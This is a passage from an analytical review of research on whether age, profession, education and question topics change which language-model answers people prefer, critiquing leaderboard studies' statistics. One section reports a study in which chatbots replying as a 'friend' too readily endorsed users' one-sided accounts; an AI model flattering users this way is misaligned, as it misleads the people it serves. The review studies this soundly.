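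An analyst could estimate how large a shift chance alone produces by shuffling the ages. Each participant would keep their votes but receive the age of another participant from the same country, chosen at random. The analyst would then refit the model to the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffle and refit a few hundred times to see how often the shift reaches 2.8 places. Anyone with enough computing time can run this test on the public dataset.

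The best evidence so far that the age effect is real is that it is about twice as large as the effects of ethnicity and politics. The groups are of similar size, so chance should shift the rankings by roughly the same amount whichever way Prolific divides people. The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, because partial pooling shrinks effects less where groups seem to differ more, which leaves in more noise along with the real differences.

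The ranking of ethnicity and politics is unreliable. Prolific's announcement, based on 27 models, described disagreement as moderate between ethnic groups and low between political ones. In the later paper, which added one model and about 2,600 comparisons, disagreement was slightly higher between political groups than between ethnic ones. The announcement and the paper may have measured disagreement differently, but a ranking that changes this easily is weak evidence about either attribute.

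Even a real shift in rank can reflect a small difference in preference. If neighbouring models are 11 Elo points apart, a shift of 2.8 places is about 31 points, enough to turn an even match into a win rate of about 54%. In the lower part of HUMAINE's ranking, where scores were closer together, an even smaller difference would produce the same shift. The paper reports the disagreement between groups in ranks, without the underlying scores, so readers cannot tell which shifts matter. Prolific said at the launch that the differences were too small to change the top of the ranking fundamentally, and warned that the gap between a model's best and worst groups might be small.

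### Ties and age

Older participants declared an overall tie in 12.5% of comparisons, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group. The paper reports this as a 29% rise in indecisiveness, which is the correct relative increase, but the absolute difference is 2.8 percentage points. With about 4,400 comparisons in each age band, that difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

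The gap was wider for task performance, where ties rose from 32% among the youngest to 39% among the oldest. On communication style, every age group declared ties 17% to 20% of the time. Perhaps older people notice differences in style as readily as anyone else but find it harder to say which answer did the task better, or are more reluctant to say so when they can't check. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* suggests that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. Alternatively, the algorithm may have given older groups more evenly matched pairs, which would produce more ties regardless of the voters' age. Comparing tie rates for the same pairs of models would show whether this explains the difference.

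If older people do find the models harder to tell apart, the models' scores would be closer together among older voters, and the same amount of noise would change their ranking more. Part of the age effect on ranks could therefore reflect weaker preferences among older people rather than different ones.

On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie. These issues probably seldom came up in chats about topics like football or dinner, though the models may also have been about equally trustworthy. Only 35% of comparisons had a winner, so a group with 2,200 comparisons has about 770 to rank 28 models, or about two for each pair of models. That is too few, so a ranking of the models that older people or Republicans trust most would be mostly noise.

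The paper also uses ties to check its assumption that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. For each combination of attributes, such as older Republicans, it compares the observed tie rate with the rate predicted by adding their separate effects. The gap between the observed and predicted rates accounts for 7% of the variation in tie rates between combinations of age and politics in the United States, and for almost 50% between combinations of politics and ethnicity in Britain.

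The misfits are small, even though these percentages sound alarming. The largest in the United States is 2 percentage points, less than one standard error for the smallest American combinations, which have about 170 comparisons each. The largest in Britain is 8.5 points, but some British combinations have very few comparisons. Black supporters of Reform UK, for example, supplied only 26, so their tie rate has a standard error of about 6 points. More fundamentally, tie rates show only how often people fail to choose, so they can't show whether a combination such as older conservatives has unusual favourites.

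### Two studies of single traits

Other researchers have asked whether groups differ in how much they like a single feature of an answer, and the role of age is harder to see in this work. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) measures how human an answer sounds by using GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate whether the text is more likely to follow "he said" or "she said" than "it said". "Hello!" scores high on this measure, and computer code scores low.

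Across five preference datasets, people tended to choose the less human-sounding answer. In PRISM, the preferred answers were about 4% less human-like than the rejected ones. For greetings, however, people preferred a friendly reply to a blunt one. In a follow-up study, some participants complained that pleasantries added words without information, or that the model was pretending to have feelings it could not have.

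Cheng and colleagues then used PRISM's profile data to look for differences by race, gender, age and familiarity with language models, and found none that were statistically significant. This is limited evidence that the groups agree, because they could differ by a substantial fraction of the overall preference without the test detecting it. PRISM has only about 1,500 participants, and the overall preference was slight. If an analyst splits a sample in half, the standard error of the difference between the halves is twice that of the overall average, and unequal groups make it larger still.

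*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) did find differences by age in the same dataset. The researchers analysed 7,960 English conversations in which participants had rated answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". They used a classifier made by Google's Jigsaw unit to estimate how likely each answer was to show qualities such as compassion, curiosity, respect, sound reasoning and toxicity (rudeness that would drive people away). They then fitted a regression that related the ratings to these qualities, allowing for differences between participants and between models.

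People gave the highest ratings to well-reasoned, nuanced answers, and lower ratings to answers that told a personal story. Toxic answers scored lower on average, though people whose own prompts were toxic minded them less.

Kyrychenko and colleagues tested whether preferences for seven qualities in answers differed by four participant characteristics: age (under or over 45), gender, ethnicity (white or not) and whether participants thought it important for AI to reflect their values. Of the 28 combinations, five passed the study's strict threshold. Participants under 45 rated toxic answers and personal stories lower than older participants did. White participants gave more credit for reasoning than other participants did. People who wanted AI to reflect their values gave less credit for reasoning and more for curiosity. No difference between men and other participants passed the threshold.

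These are mostly differences of degree. The estimated age difference for personal stories was about half the size of the average dislike of them, so older people probably disliked them too, but less strongly. The ethnic difference for reasoning was about a quarter of the average liking for it, and nothing here suggests that white and non-white participants wanted opposite things.

The two studies used the same data, but only one found a difference by age. Their measures overlap only in part. A personal story is one way for an answer to sound human, but "Happy to help!" also sounds human without telling a story. The analyses differed too. Cheng and colleagues compared average scores of preferred and rejected answers, while Kyrychenko and colleagues used every rating and held the other measured qualities constant. A real but modest age difference could easily appear in one analysis and not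 in the other.

### From traits to whole models

A model's answers combine many traits, so a group's taste for one trait need not show up in its ranking of models. Roughly,

group effect for model A ≈ sum over traits of (the group's extra liking for the trait × how much more of the trait A shows than other models)

If either factor is close to zero, the trait contributes almost nothing. For example, younger people's stronger dislike of personal stories will hardly affect a ranking of models that almost never tell them.

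Small differences can also add up. Suppose model A stands out for five traits, and each is worth 6 Elo points more to younger people than to older people. A would then gain 30 more points among younger people, which is nearly three places in the ranking imagined above. If each group cast about 1,100 votes in comparisons that included A, a 30-point difference would be two standard errors from zero. Detecting a single 6-point difference as clearly would take about 27,000 votes in each group, far more than PRISM contains. HUMAINE has only about 300 votes per model in each age band. That is too few to establish a 30-point difference for one model, but HUMAINE can combine the evidence from all 28 models. It can therefore find that age affects the ranking as a whole while a study of one trait finds no age difference, and both results can be right.

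PRISM's participants also came from about 75 countries, while HUMAINE's were American or British. PRISM's participants talked to an earlier generation of models, often about controversial subjects or their own values, while HUMAINE's mostly wanted information.

None of this explains why younger people liked Magistral. Participants as a whole ranked it second for fluidity but seventh for task performance and twelfth for trust. The later factor analysis found that the specific qualities were related to the overall verdict in nearly the same way at every age, which makes it less likely that younger people liked Magistral because they care more about a smooth conversation. Younger and older people may have disagreed about which conversations were smooth, or they may have talked about different things.

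### Has the pattern lasted?

There is little evidence that age still matters with newer models. Sinha wrote in December 2025 that age remained the largest source of disagreement, but the ranking then covered 29 models, only one more than the paper, and most of its votes were probably those used in the paper. The new model leading the ranking, Gemini 3 Pro, performed consistently well across all 22 groups, according to VentureBeat's *Gemini 3 Pro scores 69% trust in blinded testing*. This is compatible with Sinha's report, because a model can lead in every group while the groups disagree about the other models.

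By June 2026, HUMAINE covered 51 models and 50,769 votes in which people chose a winner. Prolific's review of these data has a very different tone from the paper's. It concludes that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, and calls demographic facts a "mostly empty" stand-in for the person. The review gives no new figure for rank shifts by age.

The review's evidence for the 1% concerns how much participants wrote in their comments and whether their verdicts on the four qualities agreed with their overall choice, not which models they chose. Even if the 1% did describe choices, it would not contradict the paper. Suppose a model is 31 Elo points stronger than average among younger people and 31 points weaker among older people, and would otherwise win half its comparisons. It wins 54% of the time among younger people and 46% among older people.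 If the two groups are the same size, age explains less than 1% of the variation in individual votes, yet the groups rank the model five or six places apart.

Prolific makes the same point about the difference between countries, which does persist among the 51 models. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's leading Qwen model, which Prolific describes as strong on substance, rank three to four places higher in the United States than in Britain. Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models, which Prolific considers stronger on style, rank three to four places higher in Britain. The live leaderboard now groups models into statistical tiers so that visitors do not mistake a difference of a place or two for a real one. Counting how often younger and older people place a model in different tiers would be a better test of the age difference than counting places.

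## Do profession and education change which answers people prefer?

Profession appears to affect which models people prefer, though the average effect in the largest study is small. Specialist training can matter much more when people judge work in their own field. In a study of fiction, readers with degrees in creative writing rejected AI-written passages that other readers preferred to human-written ones. Researchers have published very little on how education in general affects preferences.

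### Scale's test of 12 professions

The largest study of profession is by Gu and colleagues at Scale AI, published in January 2026. They took each user's most recent job title from their résumé and had a language model sort the titles into 12 categories, such as software engineering and healthcare. They tested whether profession helps predict votes, using 108,176 prompts from comparisons made between May 2024 and November 2025.

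The likelihood-ratio statistic was 392.62 with 209 extra terms, about nine standard deviations above the value expected by chance. It remained significant with controls for prompt topic.

Repeated votes from the same people can inflate a statistic like this one, but they would have to nearly double it to explain the whole result, which seems unlikely. In September 2025, Scale AI reported that about 60% of its voters had made three comparisons or fewer, and that 95% of all comparisons came from people who had made fewer than 20.

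However, the effect is small. The gain in log-likelihood is half the test statistic, or about 196, which is about 0.002 per vote if every prompt entered the test as one vote. This estimate is rough because Gu and colleagues do not say how many votes the test used or how it treated ties. A gain of 0.002 means that knowing a voter's profession raised the probability the ranking model gave to the voter's actual choice by about 0.2%, for example from 60% to 60.1%.

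Even this overstates the effect, since 209 terms unrelated to preferences would have produced slightly more than half of the gain by chance. The rest of the gain is about 0.0008 in log-likelihood per vote. In an evenly matched pair, shifting the win rate by d adds about 2d² to the log-likelihood per vote, so the rest corresponds to a typical shift of 2 percentage points, or about 14 Elo points.

Even with an average this small, preferences could differ a lot in some comparisons. If the whole effect came from a tenth of the comparisons, the typical shift in those would be about 6.5 percentage points, or 45 Elo points. Broad categories can also hide differences, since a category for law and policy may put trial lawyers and policy analysts together. Any job titles that the language model misclassified would make the professions look more alike than they are.

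### Software engineers and Claude

Gu and colleagues used 32,535 comparisons about coding tasks to rank the models separately for software engineers and for everyone else. The engineers gave higher scores to all four entries from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family: Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, each with and without extended reasoning before the answer. The researchers call the difference a "huge bump" and show it in a chart, but don't state the Elo gaps.

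The size of the gaps matters because these models had little time to collect votes. Their version names include the dates 29 September and 1 October 2025, so votes on them must have come from about the last two months of the study. If a model had received 500 votes from engineers and 500 from other people, the difference between its scores in the two groups would have a standard error of about 22 Elo points, and a gap of less than about 45 points could easily be noise.

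Chance is less likely to explain the result when four models' scores all move in the same direction. Scale holds Llama 4 Maverick's score fixed, so a lower opinion of that model among engineers would have raised every other model's score in that group. But Gu and colleagues single out the Claude models, which suggests that the others gained less.

The other voters included people in data and IT jobs, many of whom write code for a living, so the gap between engineers and people who can't program may be larger than the one in the chart. Engineers may also have chosen Claude for coding more often, in which case they more often judged its answers in conversations it had already shaped. Scale's technical report describes only one adjustment for the model already in use, and it is the same for all professions.

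### Better judges or different needs?

Engineers might prefer Claude's code because they notice mistakes that other people miss. Suppose an accountant asks for a program that counts the days until an invoice is due. Answer A is short and correct. Answer B explains every line, but its program fails when the due date falls in the following year. An engineer would see the bug and choose A, while the accountant, who can't read the code, might choose B. The accountant wants working code as much as the engineer does and would probably switch to A after learning about the bug.

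Even if both programs work, the engineer may still choose A because the explanation gets in the way, and the accountant may choose B because it will be easier to change later without help. Neither has made a mistake, and telling them more about the code would not make them vote the same way.

Whose votes should count depends on which of these explanations is right. If engineers are better at spotting faults, their votes are better evidence of what everyone wants, and even a ranking for accountants should rely on engineers' votes. If the two groups have different needs, a ranking based on engineers' votes would lead accountants to code they can't follow, and each group would be better served by a ranking based on its own votes.

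Coding is a good area for testing whether engineers prefer different answers because they notice more faults, since running both programs shows whether each one works. If engineers chose the working program more often than other people did, and the two groups agreed whenever both programs worked, then engineers' ability to spot faults would explain the difference. Both groups would have to judge the same pairs of answers, but people on Scale's platform vote on answers to their own prompts, and an engineer's coding question may be quite unlike an accountant's.

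### What experts notice

Several studies in medicine and mental health have shown the same answers to experts and lay people. In an early one, which used a model that is now long out of date, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*) had four physicians grade AI answers to 150 questions from a medical website. Their combined grades put 44% of the answers in a low-accuracy group. Lay readers then rated a selection of AI answers and doctors' answers without knowing who had written which. They rated the accurate AI answers above the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones about as highly as the doctors'.

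This fits the idea that experts catch what other people miss, although some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been vague or incomplete rather than wrong. An answer could receive that label if three physicians marked it "maybe" and the fourth marked it accurate.

A common problem in emotional support is that an answer agrees too readily with the user. Someone who writes that their sister ruined the holiday on purpose may feel better if a chatbot agrees, but the chatbot has heard only one side. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) call this endorsement, which they define as accepting the user's view of what happened or who was to blame. They had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instructions, as a close friend, and as a licensed therapist. The replies written as a friend endorsed the user's account more often than those written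 as a therapist, and offered fewer alternative ways to see the situation.

The researchers then asked 94 lay raters, all American adults, to read one post each, along with all three replies. Two raters with clinical training marked 60 of the same replies. They agreed on 30 instances of endorsement, but most of the lay raters noticed only 18 of these (60%). The lay raters found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with average ratings of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

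With only thirty instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also found endorsement hard to judge. Their agreement score was 0.40, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement is not always a fault. If someone's sister really did ruin the holiday, it may be right to tell them so.

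The trained raters marked what each reply did, but the study does not report which replies they would have preferred. It therefore shows a difference in what people notice, which may or may not affect how they vote.

### When the votes agree anyway

Skill at spotting errors changes which answer a person prefers only if the errors decide which answer is better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, a beginner, an advanced practitioner and an expert judged the same 70 pairs of answers, each with one answer by a physician and one by ChatGPT. The expert found factual errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers, the beginner in 32 and the advanced practitioner in 23. Yet they preferred the physician's answer in 70, 69 and 68 pairs, respectively.

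The expert found the most errors, but the beginner found more than the advanced evaluator. The study had only one person at each level, so differences in strictness could easily outweigh differences in knowledge. It is better evidence that people can disagree about what is wrong with an answer and still make the same choice.

Patients and specialists also agreed in a German study of connective tissue diseases. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, collected 80 questions from patient organisations. Twenty patients, five for each of four diseases, and five rheumatologists ranked answers from Claude 4.0 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google Search. Both groups most often ranked Gemini first (patients 59% of the time, rheumatologists 63%) and Google last (55% and 57%). Part of the agreement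 about Google was automatic, because the researchers ranked it last for the eight questions it returned no answer to.

The rheumatologists thought all four systems were medically sound, giving them average correctness ratings between 1.23 and 1.98 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (inadequate). There were few serious errors to catch, so the study can't show what would have happened if the most pleasant answer had been wrong.

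People within each group disagreed a great deal. On a scale from roughly 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), agreement was 0.11 among rheumatologists and between 0.07 and 0.20 among patients, depending on what they rated. Two rheumatologists could therefore differ more about a particular answer than the average rheumatologist and the average patient did.

Therapists and general users also agreed in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), where both groups rated AI answers above those of licensed therapists. In a preliminary survey, *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses*, physicians at every level of clinical experience preferred AI answers to other physicians' answers. But both studies compared AI answers with human ones, and experts and lay people who all prefer AI answers may still disagree about which AI model is best.

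*Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the model rankings produced by ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts, who judged the same pairs of answers in the MultiPref dataset. The two experts who judged each pair disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Even so, the experts' and crowdworkers' labels produced the same ranking, because many of the disagreements cancelled out.

Identical rankings are weaker evidence of agreement when they cover few models, as these did. If the models are far apart in quality, different sets of votes can produce the same ranking. The individual votes still matter to developers who train a model on them, because the model learns from each one. *Whose Gold?* also tested three language models as judges, and all three agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. Developers who replace human voters with such judges may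 therefore get judgments closer to the crowd's preferences.

### Fiction and trained readers

Experts and general readers made opposite choices in a study of literary writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes to produce passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. In blind comparisons, 28 readers with a graduate degree in creative writing (a Master of Fine Arts, or MFA) and 516 general readers made 10,920 choices between a human passage and an AI one.

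For writing quality, the odds ratio in favour of AI was 0.13 among the MFA readers and 1.82 among the general readers. These correspond to AI win rates of about 27% and 57%. The ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds of an AI win, and the win rates are calculated from its square root. Treating 0.13 as the ordinary odds would wrongly give a win rate of about 12%.

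The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 of the authors by training it further on each author's complete works. Both groups now preferred the AI passages, and the general readers preferred them by a wider margin.

| AI passages | Chosen by MFA readers | Chosen by general readers |
|---|---|---|
| Written from instructions | about 27% | about 57% |
| Written after fine-tuning | 58% | 70% |

The first row shows a clear reversal in preference between MFA readers and general readers. In Elo terms, AI trailed the human writers by about 180 points among MFA readers and led by about 50 among general readers. This 230-point gap is far larger than Scale's average effect for profession, but the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because Scale's voters compared AI models with each other, mostly outside their own fields.

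Results from AI-detection software suggest that the MFA readers may have noticed faults that the general readers missed. The software recognised 97% of the passages written from instructions, but only 3% of those written after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the more confidently the software classified a passage as AI-written, the less the MFA readers liked it, while the general readers did not mark such passages down. Stylistic features, especially clichés, accounted for about 16% of the link for MFA readers.

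The general readers may have overlooked the clichés, or noticed them and not minded. Researchers can't tell which from the choices alone. They could ask these readers to underline clichés, or show them passages that an MFA reader had already marked, and see whether their choices changed.

The MFA readers were not neutral judges either. They wrote some of the human passages, and although they never judged their own, they judged those of writers with the same kind of training. A reader who recognises a passage as AI-written can also vote against it for that reason, even in a blind comparison. The general readers hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement score for quality was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the MFA readers, so their 57% reflects a weak shared preference and many individual ones.

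### Whose vote for which question?

When an answer can be wrong, experts and users can each judge the part they know best. Physicians can rule out medical answers that are inaccurate or risky, and patients can choose among the rest, since a physician has no special insight into which explanation a patient will understand. This approach needs more than one expert, because if two experts disagree about half the time, as they did in MultiPref, a single expert's vote is weak evidence even about quality.

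Judging answers meant for teaching also requires evidence beyond preference votes. Salinas (2026) had 16 American law professors judge 2,918 anonymous comparisons between answers by people and by language models to questions from contracts courses. The professors rated the models' answers far above those of their colleagues. They are well qualified to say whether an answer gets the law right, but the answers are meant for students. Testing what students remember a week later would be a better measure of how well the answers teach than votes by professors or students.

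The quality of fiction can't be checked against facts the way a drug dose in a medical answer can. If general readers enjoy a passage that MFA readers find full of clichés, a publisher that sells to general readers has good reason to count their votes. The MFA readers' votes would matter more to a literary magazine, or to general readers who want to learn what they have missed.

### The thin evidence on education

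The general readers in the fiction study were all college-educated, so the two groups differ in specialised training rather than in having a college education. Very few studies have looked at education itself.

In the pilot that preceded HUMAINE, Prolific asked participants about their education in detail but then reduced the answers to two categories, college and no college (Gordon, 2025, *How Prolific is building the world’s most user-centered LLM leaderboard*). The 514 participants, all Americans, each completed six everyday tasks, such as planning a week of meals or writing to an employer after an interview. They used a different, randomly chosen model for each task and rated it on seven qualities without knowing which model it was.

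The design is better suited to comparing people by education than HUMAINE's free conversations are. Everyone worked on the same six tasks, so graduates could not favour a model just because they had asked it different questions. Each person also rated all six models, which helps distinguish a group that likes a particular model from a group that rates every model highly. If about half of the participants had been to college and their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, the pilot could detect a difference of about a quarter of a point on its seven-point scale.

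Gordon explains how Prolific calculated scores for each demographic group but gives no results by education. Prolific combined education with age, sex, ethnicity, politics and type of area, which makes 864 possible combinations, and then weighted the predictions for each combination by its share of the American population. There were only 514 participants, so most of the predictions had to come from the statistical model's assumptions rather than from people who fitted the description. HUMAINE later left education out of its groups.

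Scale AI probably has enough data to rank models separately for users with different levels of education. Only 5.1% of its users had a high school education or less, but if they made the same share of the comparisons in the profession study, they supplied about 5,500, more than twice as many as a typical HUMAINE group. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) advertised education level as one of the ways to divide the company's ranking. It reports which models led in different regions, age groups and languages, but neither it nor the technical report gives results for education.

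Scale's categories would make such a ranking hard to interpret. The "college" group contains people currently studying for a degree, and the "professional" group contains people who have finished one and work in a professional field, so a student could move into the second group by graduating and finding a job. Students are usually younger than people with established careers, so a difference in preferences between the two groups could easily be due to age.

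The only direct result comes from a small German survey about a single question. Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues (2026), in *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication*, showed 224 people two replies to a post on a health forum, one by a physiotherapist and one by ChatGPT-4. Most people preferred ChatGPT's reply. For each step up in education, from a basic school certificate to a university degree, the odds that a person rated ChatGPT's reply as more empathetic were 1.86 times as high. Education had no significant relationship with which reply people found easier to understand. A professional background in health did not significantly affect either judgement, although more than a third of the participants had a degree in a health-related field.

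The result for empathy is fragile because only 32 participants did not favour ChatGPT on empathy, and only 13 had left school without a qualification for university or vocational training. The physiotherapist's reply always came first and was about 55 words long, while ChatGPT's was about 290 words long, with headings and detailed exercises. People with more education may have seen more empathy in ChatGPT's reply or just given it more credit for effort.

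An analyst could get better evidence without a new survey by using the public PRISM and Community Alignment data to test whether education affects which answers people prefer, controlling for age and country.

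## Do groups want different answers or ask different questions?

Groups both want different answers and ask different questions, and the two are hard to separate. In Scale AI's data, controlling for the topic of the prompt removes about half of the measured effect of profession. The remaining half could come from different tastes in answers, or from differences between questions that the topic labels are too broad to capture.

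### Same tastes, opposite rankings

In the earlier example, the 200 younger users chose model A over model B 60% of the time, and the 200 older users chose it 45% of the time. This gap could arise even if everyone judged answers in exactly the same way. It could happen if A won 65% of comparisons about code and 40% of comparisons about health in both groups, but the younger users asked mostly about code and the older users mostly about health.

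| | Code questions | Health questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | A wins 104 of 160 (65%) | A wins 16 of 40 (40%) | A wins 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Older users | A wins 26 of 40 (65%) | A wins 64 of 160 (40%) | A wins 90 of 200 (45%) |

Age has no effect on how anyone judges an answer, but the two groups rank the models in opposite orders. If the regression allowed A's lead to differ between code and health questions, it would show no effect of age.

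Choosing the models at random ensures that A and B receive similar questions, but it does not prevent this kind of confounding, because younger and older people still ask different questions.

Different questions can also hide a real difference in taste. Suppose older users like A less than younger users do on both topics, and A wins only 55% of their code comparisons and 30% of their health comparisons. If 80% of older users' questions are about code, compared with 40% of younger users' questions, A wins half the time in both groups.

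Whether this matters depends on the decision. In the example in the table, an older person who wants to pay for only one chatbot should probably choose B, because it is better at what older people mostly ask about. The uncorrected ranking is the right one to use for that choice, but a developer would be wrong to conclude from it that older people want a different kind of answer to the same health question. Anyone who can switch freely between the chatbots should use A for code and B for health, whatever their age.

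### What different people ask

Gu and colleagues sorted 583,043 opening prompts from Scale's users into four types: seeking knowledge, solving a problem, working on a text and casual chat. Problem solving made up 71% of prompts from software engineers, 58% from people in data, IT and cybersecurity, and 52% from other engineers and scientists. It was also the most common type among people in law and policy, but they asked for help with a text (32%) more often than for information (29%).

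The groups also asked about different subjects. Technology accounted for 77.5% of software engineers' problem-solving prompts, so more than half of all their prompts were for help with technical problems. Health and medicine made up only 34.5% of health professionals' requests for knowledge.

Scale's users are contributors to an AI data company, but ordinary ChatGPT users also differ in what they use it for. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an economics working paper based on OpenAI's internal data, found that work-related use was more common among educated users in highly paid professional jobs. About 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree were for work, compared with 46% for those with only a bachelor's degree and 48% for those with some graduate education. Adjusting for other characteristics cut these differences roughly in half. The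 researchers used a protected data linkage to study education and occupation without exposing individual users' records.

Work accounted for 57% of ChatGPT messages from people in computer-related jobs and 50% of those from people in management and business. Writing made up 52% of the management and business group's work messages, the highest share in any occupational group, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Becomes Creative Partner For Marketers, Study Finds*. Work-related use also rises with age, as Gizmodo noted in its account of the paper. On a site with similar users, comparing rankings between age groups would therefore partly compare work tasks with personal ones.

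Occupation determines only part of what people ask, even at work. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI report, compared more than 800,000 work messages from American ChatGPT users in eight occupational groups with a government database of the tasks each occupation usually involves. Generic tasks, such as writing emails or scheduling meetings, accounted for 61.5% of the messages. Another 21.8% matched the user's own occupation, and 16.8% matched someone else's. Designers had the highest share of messages about other occupations' work, at 35.2%, compared with 18.5% for engineers.

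This overlap helps analysts. Because marketers also ask about code, an analyst can compare how they and engineers judge answers to similar questions.

### Scale's test with topic held fixed

Gu and colleagues repeated their test of profession, controlling for prompt topic. The likelihood-ratio statistic fell from 392.62 to 304.65, with 209 extra terms in both tests, and remained significant.

This is a fall of 22%, but the excess over the 209 expected by chance fell by nearly half, from about 184 to about 96. The typical shift in win rate falls from 2 percentage points to about 1.5 (equivalent to 10 Elo points), by the rough calculation used earlier for profession.

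The result is also less secure. If repeated votes from the same people inflated the statistic by about 25%, that would now be enough to explain why it passes the usual 5% significance threshold, whereas before it would have taken about 60%.

Groups can ask very different questions within the same broad topic. Health professionals sent 11% of all the health prompts on Scale's platform, but 24% of those about surgery and only 2.5% of those about sleep and fatigue. A health prompt from a professional was therefore about two and a half times as likely as one from anyone else to be about surgery, and about a fifth as likely to be about sleep and fatigue. Legal professionals sent 3.7% of all legal prompts but 16.6% of those about pleadings, motions and briefs. Immigration questions came mostly from people outside the legal profession.

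The same problem affects the finding that software engineers gave Claude 4.5 models higher scores on coding tasks. People in software and IT jobs sent 30% of all technology prompts, but half of those about managing large-scale computing infrastructure and only 22% of those about spreadsheets and similar tools. If engineers' coding prompts also differed from other people's, engineers may have preferred Claude because it was better at the kinds of coding they asked about.

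Experts also ask harder questions. Scale classified 61.2% of medical professionals' health prompts and 50.7% of legal professionals' legal prompts as highly difficult. Suppose model A wins 60% of comparisons on hard health questions and 40% on easier ones, whoever is voting. If 61% of professionals' health questions are hard but only 20% of other people's are, A wins 52% of the time among professionals and 44% among everyone else. The groups appear to prefer different models, even though everyone has the same taste and the analyst compared only health questions.

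Finer labels would reduce this problem, but they would leave fewer votes for each label. With 20 models, every new topic adds 19 terms to the regression. A thousand topics would need about 19,000 terms, and Scale's 108,176 prompts would average only about 108 per topic.

### PRISM's free and guided conversations

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues warned about this kind of confounding in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), before Scale published its results. In their example, men ask more questions about aliens and GPT-4 has little knowledge of aliens, so men seem to dislike GPT-4.

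The participants were 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries and recruited through Prolific. They included groups in Britain and the United States that roughly matched each country's census by age, ethnicity and gender. Participants supplied profile data, rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity, and described their values in their own words.

In late 2023, 1,396 of these participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something people in their community or country would disagree about. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest. The models were told to answer in 50 words or fewer,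 partly to stop differences in length from affecting the ratings.

The researchers used software to sort 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics, then tested whether people's characteristics predicted which topics they raised. With the type of conversation held constant, 11% of the coefficients passed a threshold that only about 1% would pass by chance. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Participants from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did.

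People from different backgrounds often asked similar questions. In 84% of small clusters of closely related prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random sample. One cluster, about whether God exists, had prompts from seven religious and seven non-religious people. Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences still differed within such clusters, so different questions can't explain all the disagreement. But two people who asked the same question would usually have seen answers from different sets of models, which could also produce different ratings.

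The researchers compared the models using 6,669 conversations from participants who had completed equal numbers of each conversation type. The rankings still depended on what people discussed. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Refusals may be part of the reason, since people rated them much lower than other answers, and a model that avoids controversy will refuse more often when asked about abortion than about recipes.

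The rankings also varied by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Each region contributed the same mix of conversation types but not necessarily the same mix of topics, so different questions could explain these shifts. The shifts could also be noise, because the order of the top ten models was highly unstable when Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, and some of the regional samples were probably not much larger.

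Individuals disagreed a great deal even within one country. When people in the American sample saw the most popular model alongside three others, they preferred it 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred another model more than half the time.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. Compared with a representative sample, a sample of 100 white participants tended to choose a model that suited the whole population slightly better but left non-white participants worse off. A choice can therefore be better on average but worse for a minority, whether that minority wants different answers or asks different questions.

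### Estimating taste without profiles

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, a preliminary economics paper, separates the effects of people and prompts on Arena, where the public data contain no profiles. The paper treats each vote as a consumer's choice between two products whose value depends on their features. In simplified form:

value of an answer = sum over features of (taste for the feature × amount of the feature) + the model's other qualities + chance

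taste for a feature = average taste + adjustment for the prompt + adjustment for the person

The features include properties of the answer, such as its length, tone, reading difficulty and use of tables, and properties of the model, such as its scores on knowledge and coding tests. A voter chooses the more valuable answer, or rates both as bad if neither is good enough.

To estimate the adjustment for the prompt, Caoui converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. A statistical method then reduces the list to three scores that help predict which features people will reward. This allows tastes to vary between two prompts on the same topic without labeling every kind of question separately. For each feature, the adjustment for the person comes from a bell-shaped distribution whose width Caoui estimates.

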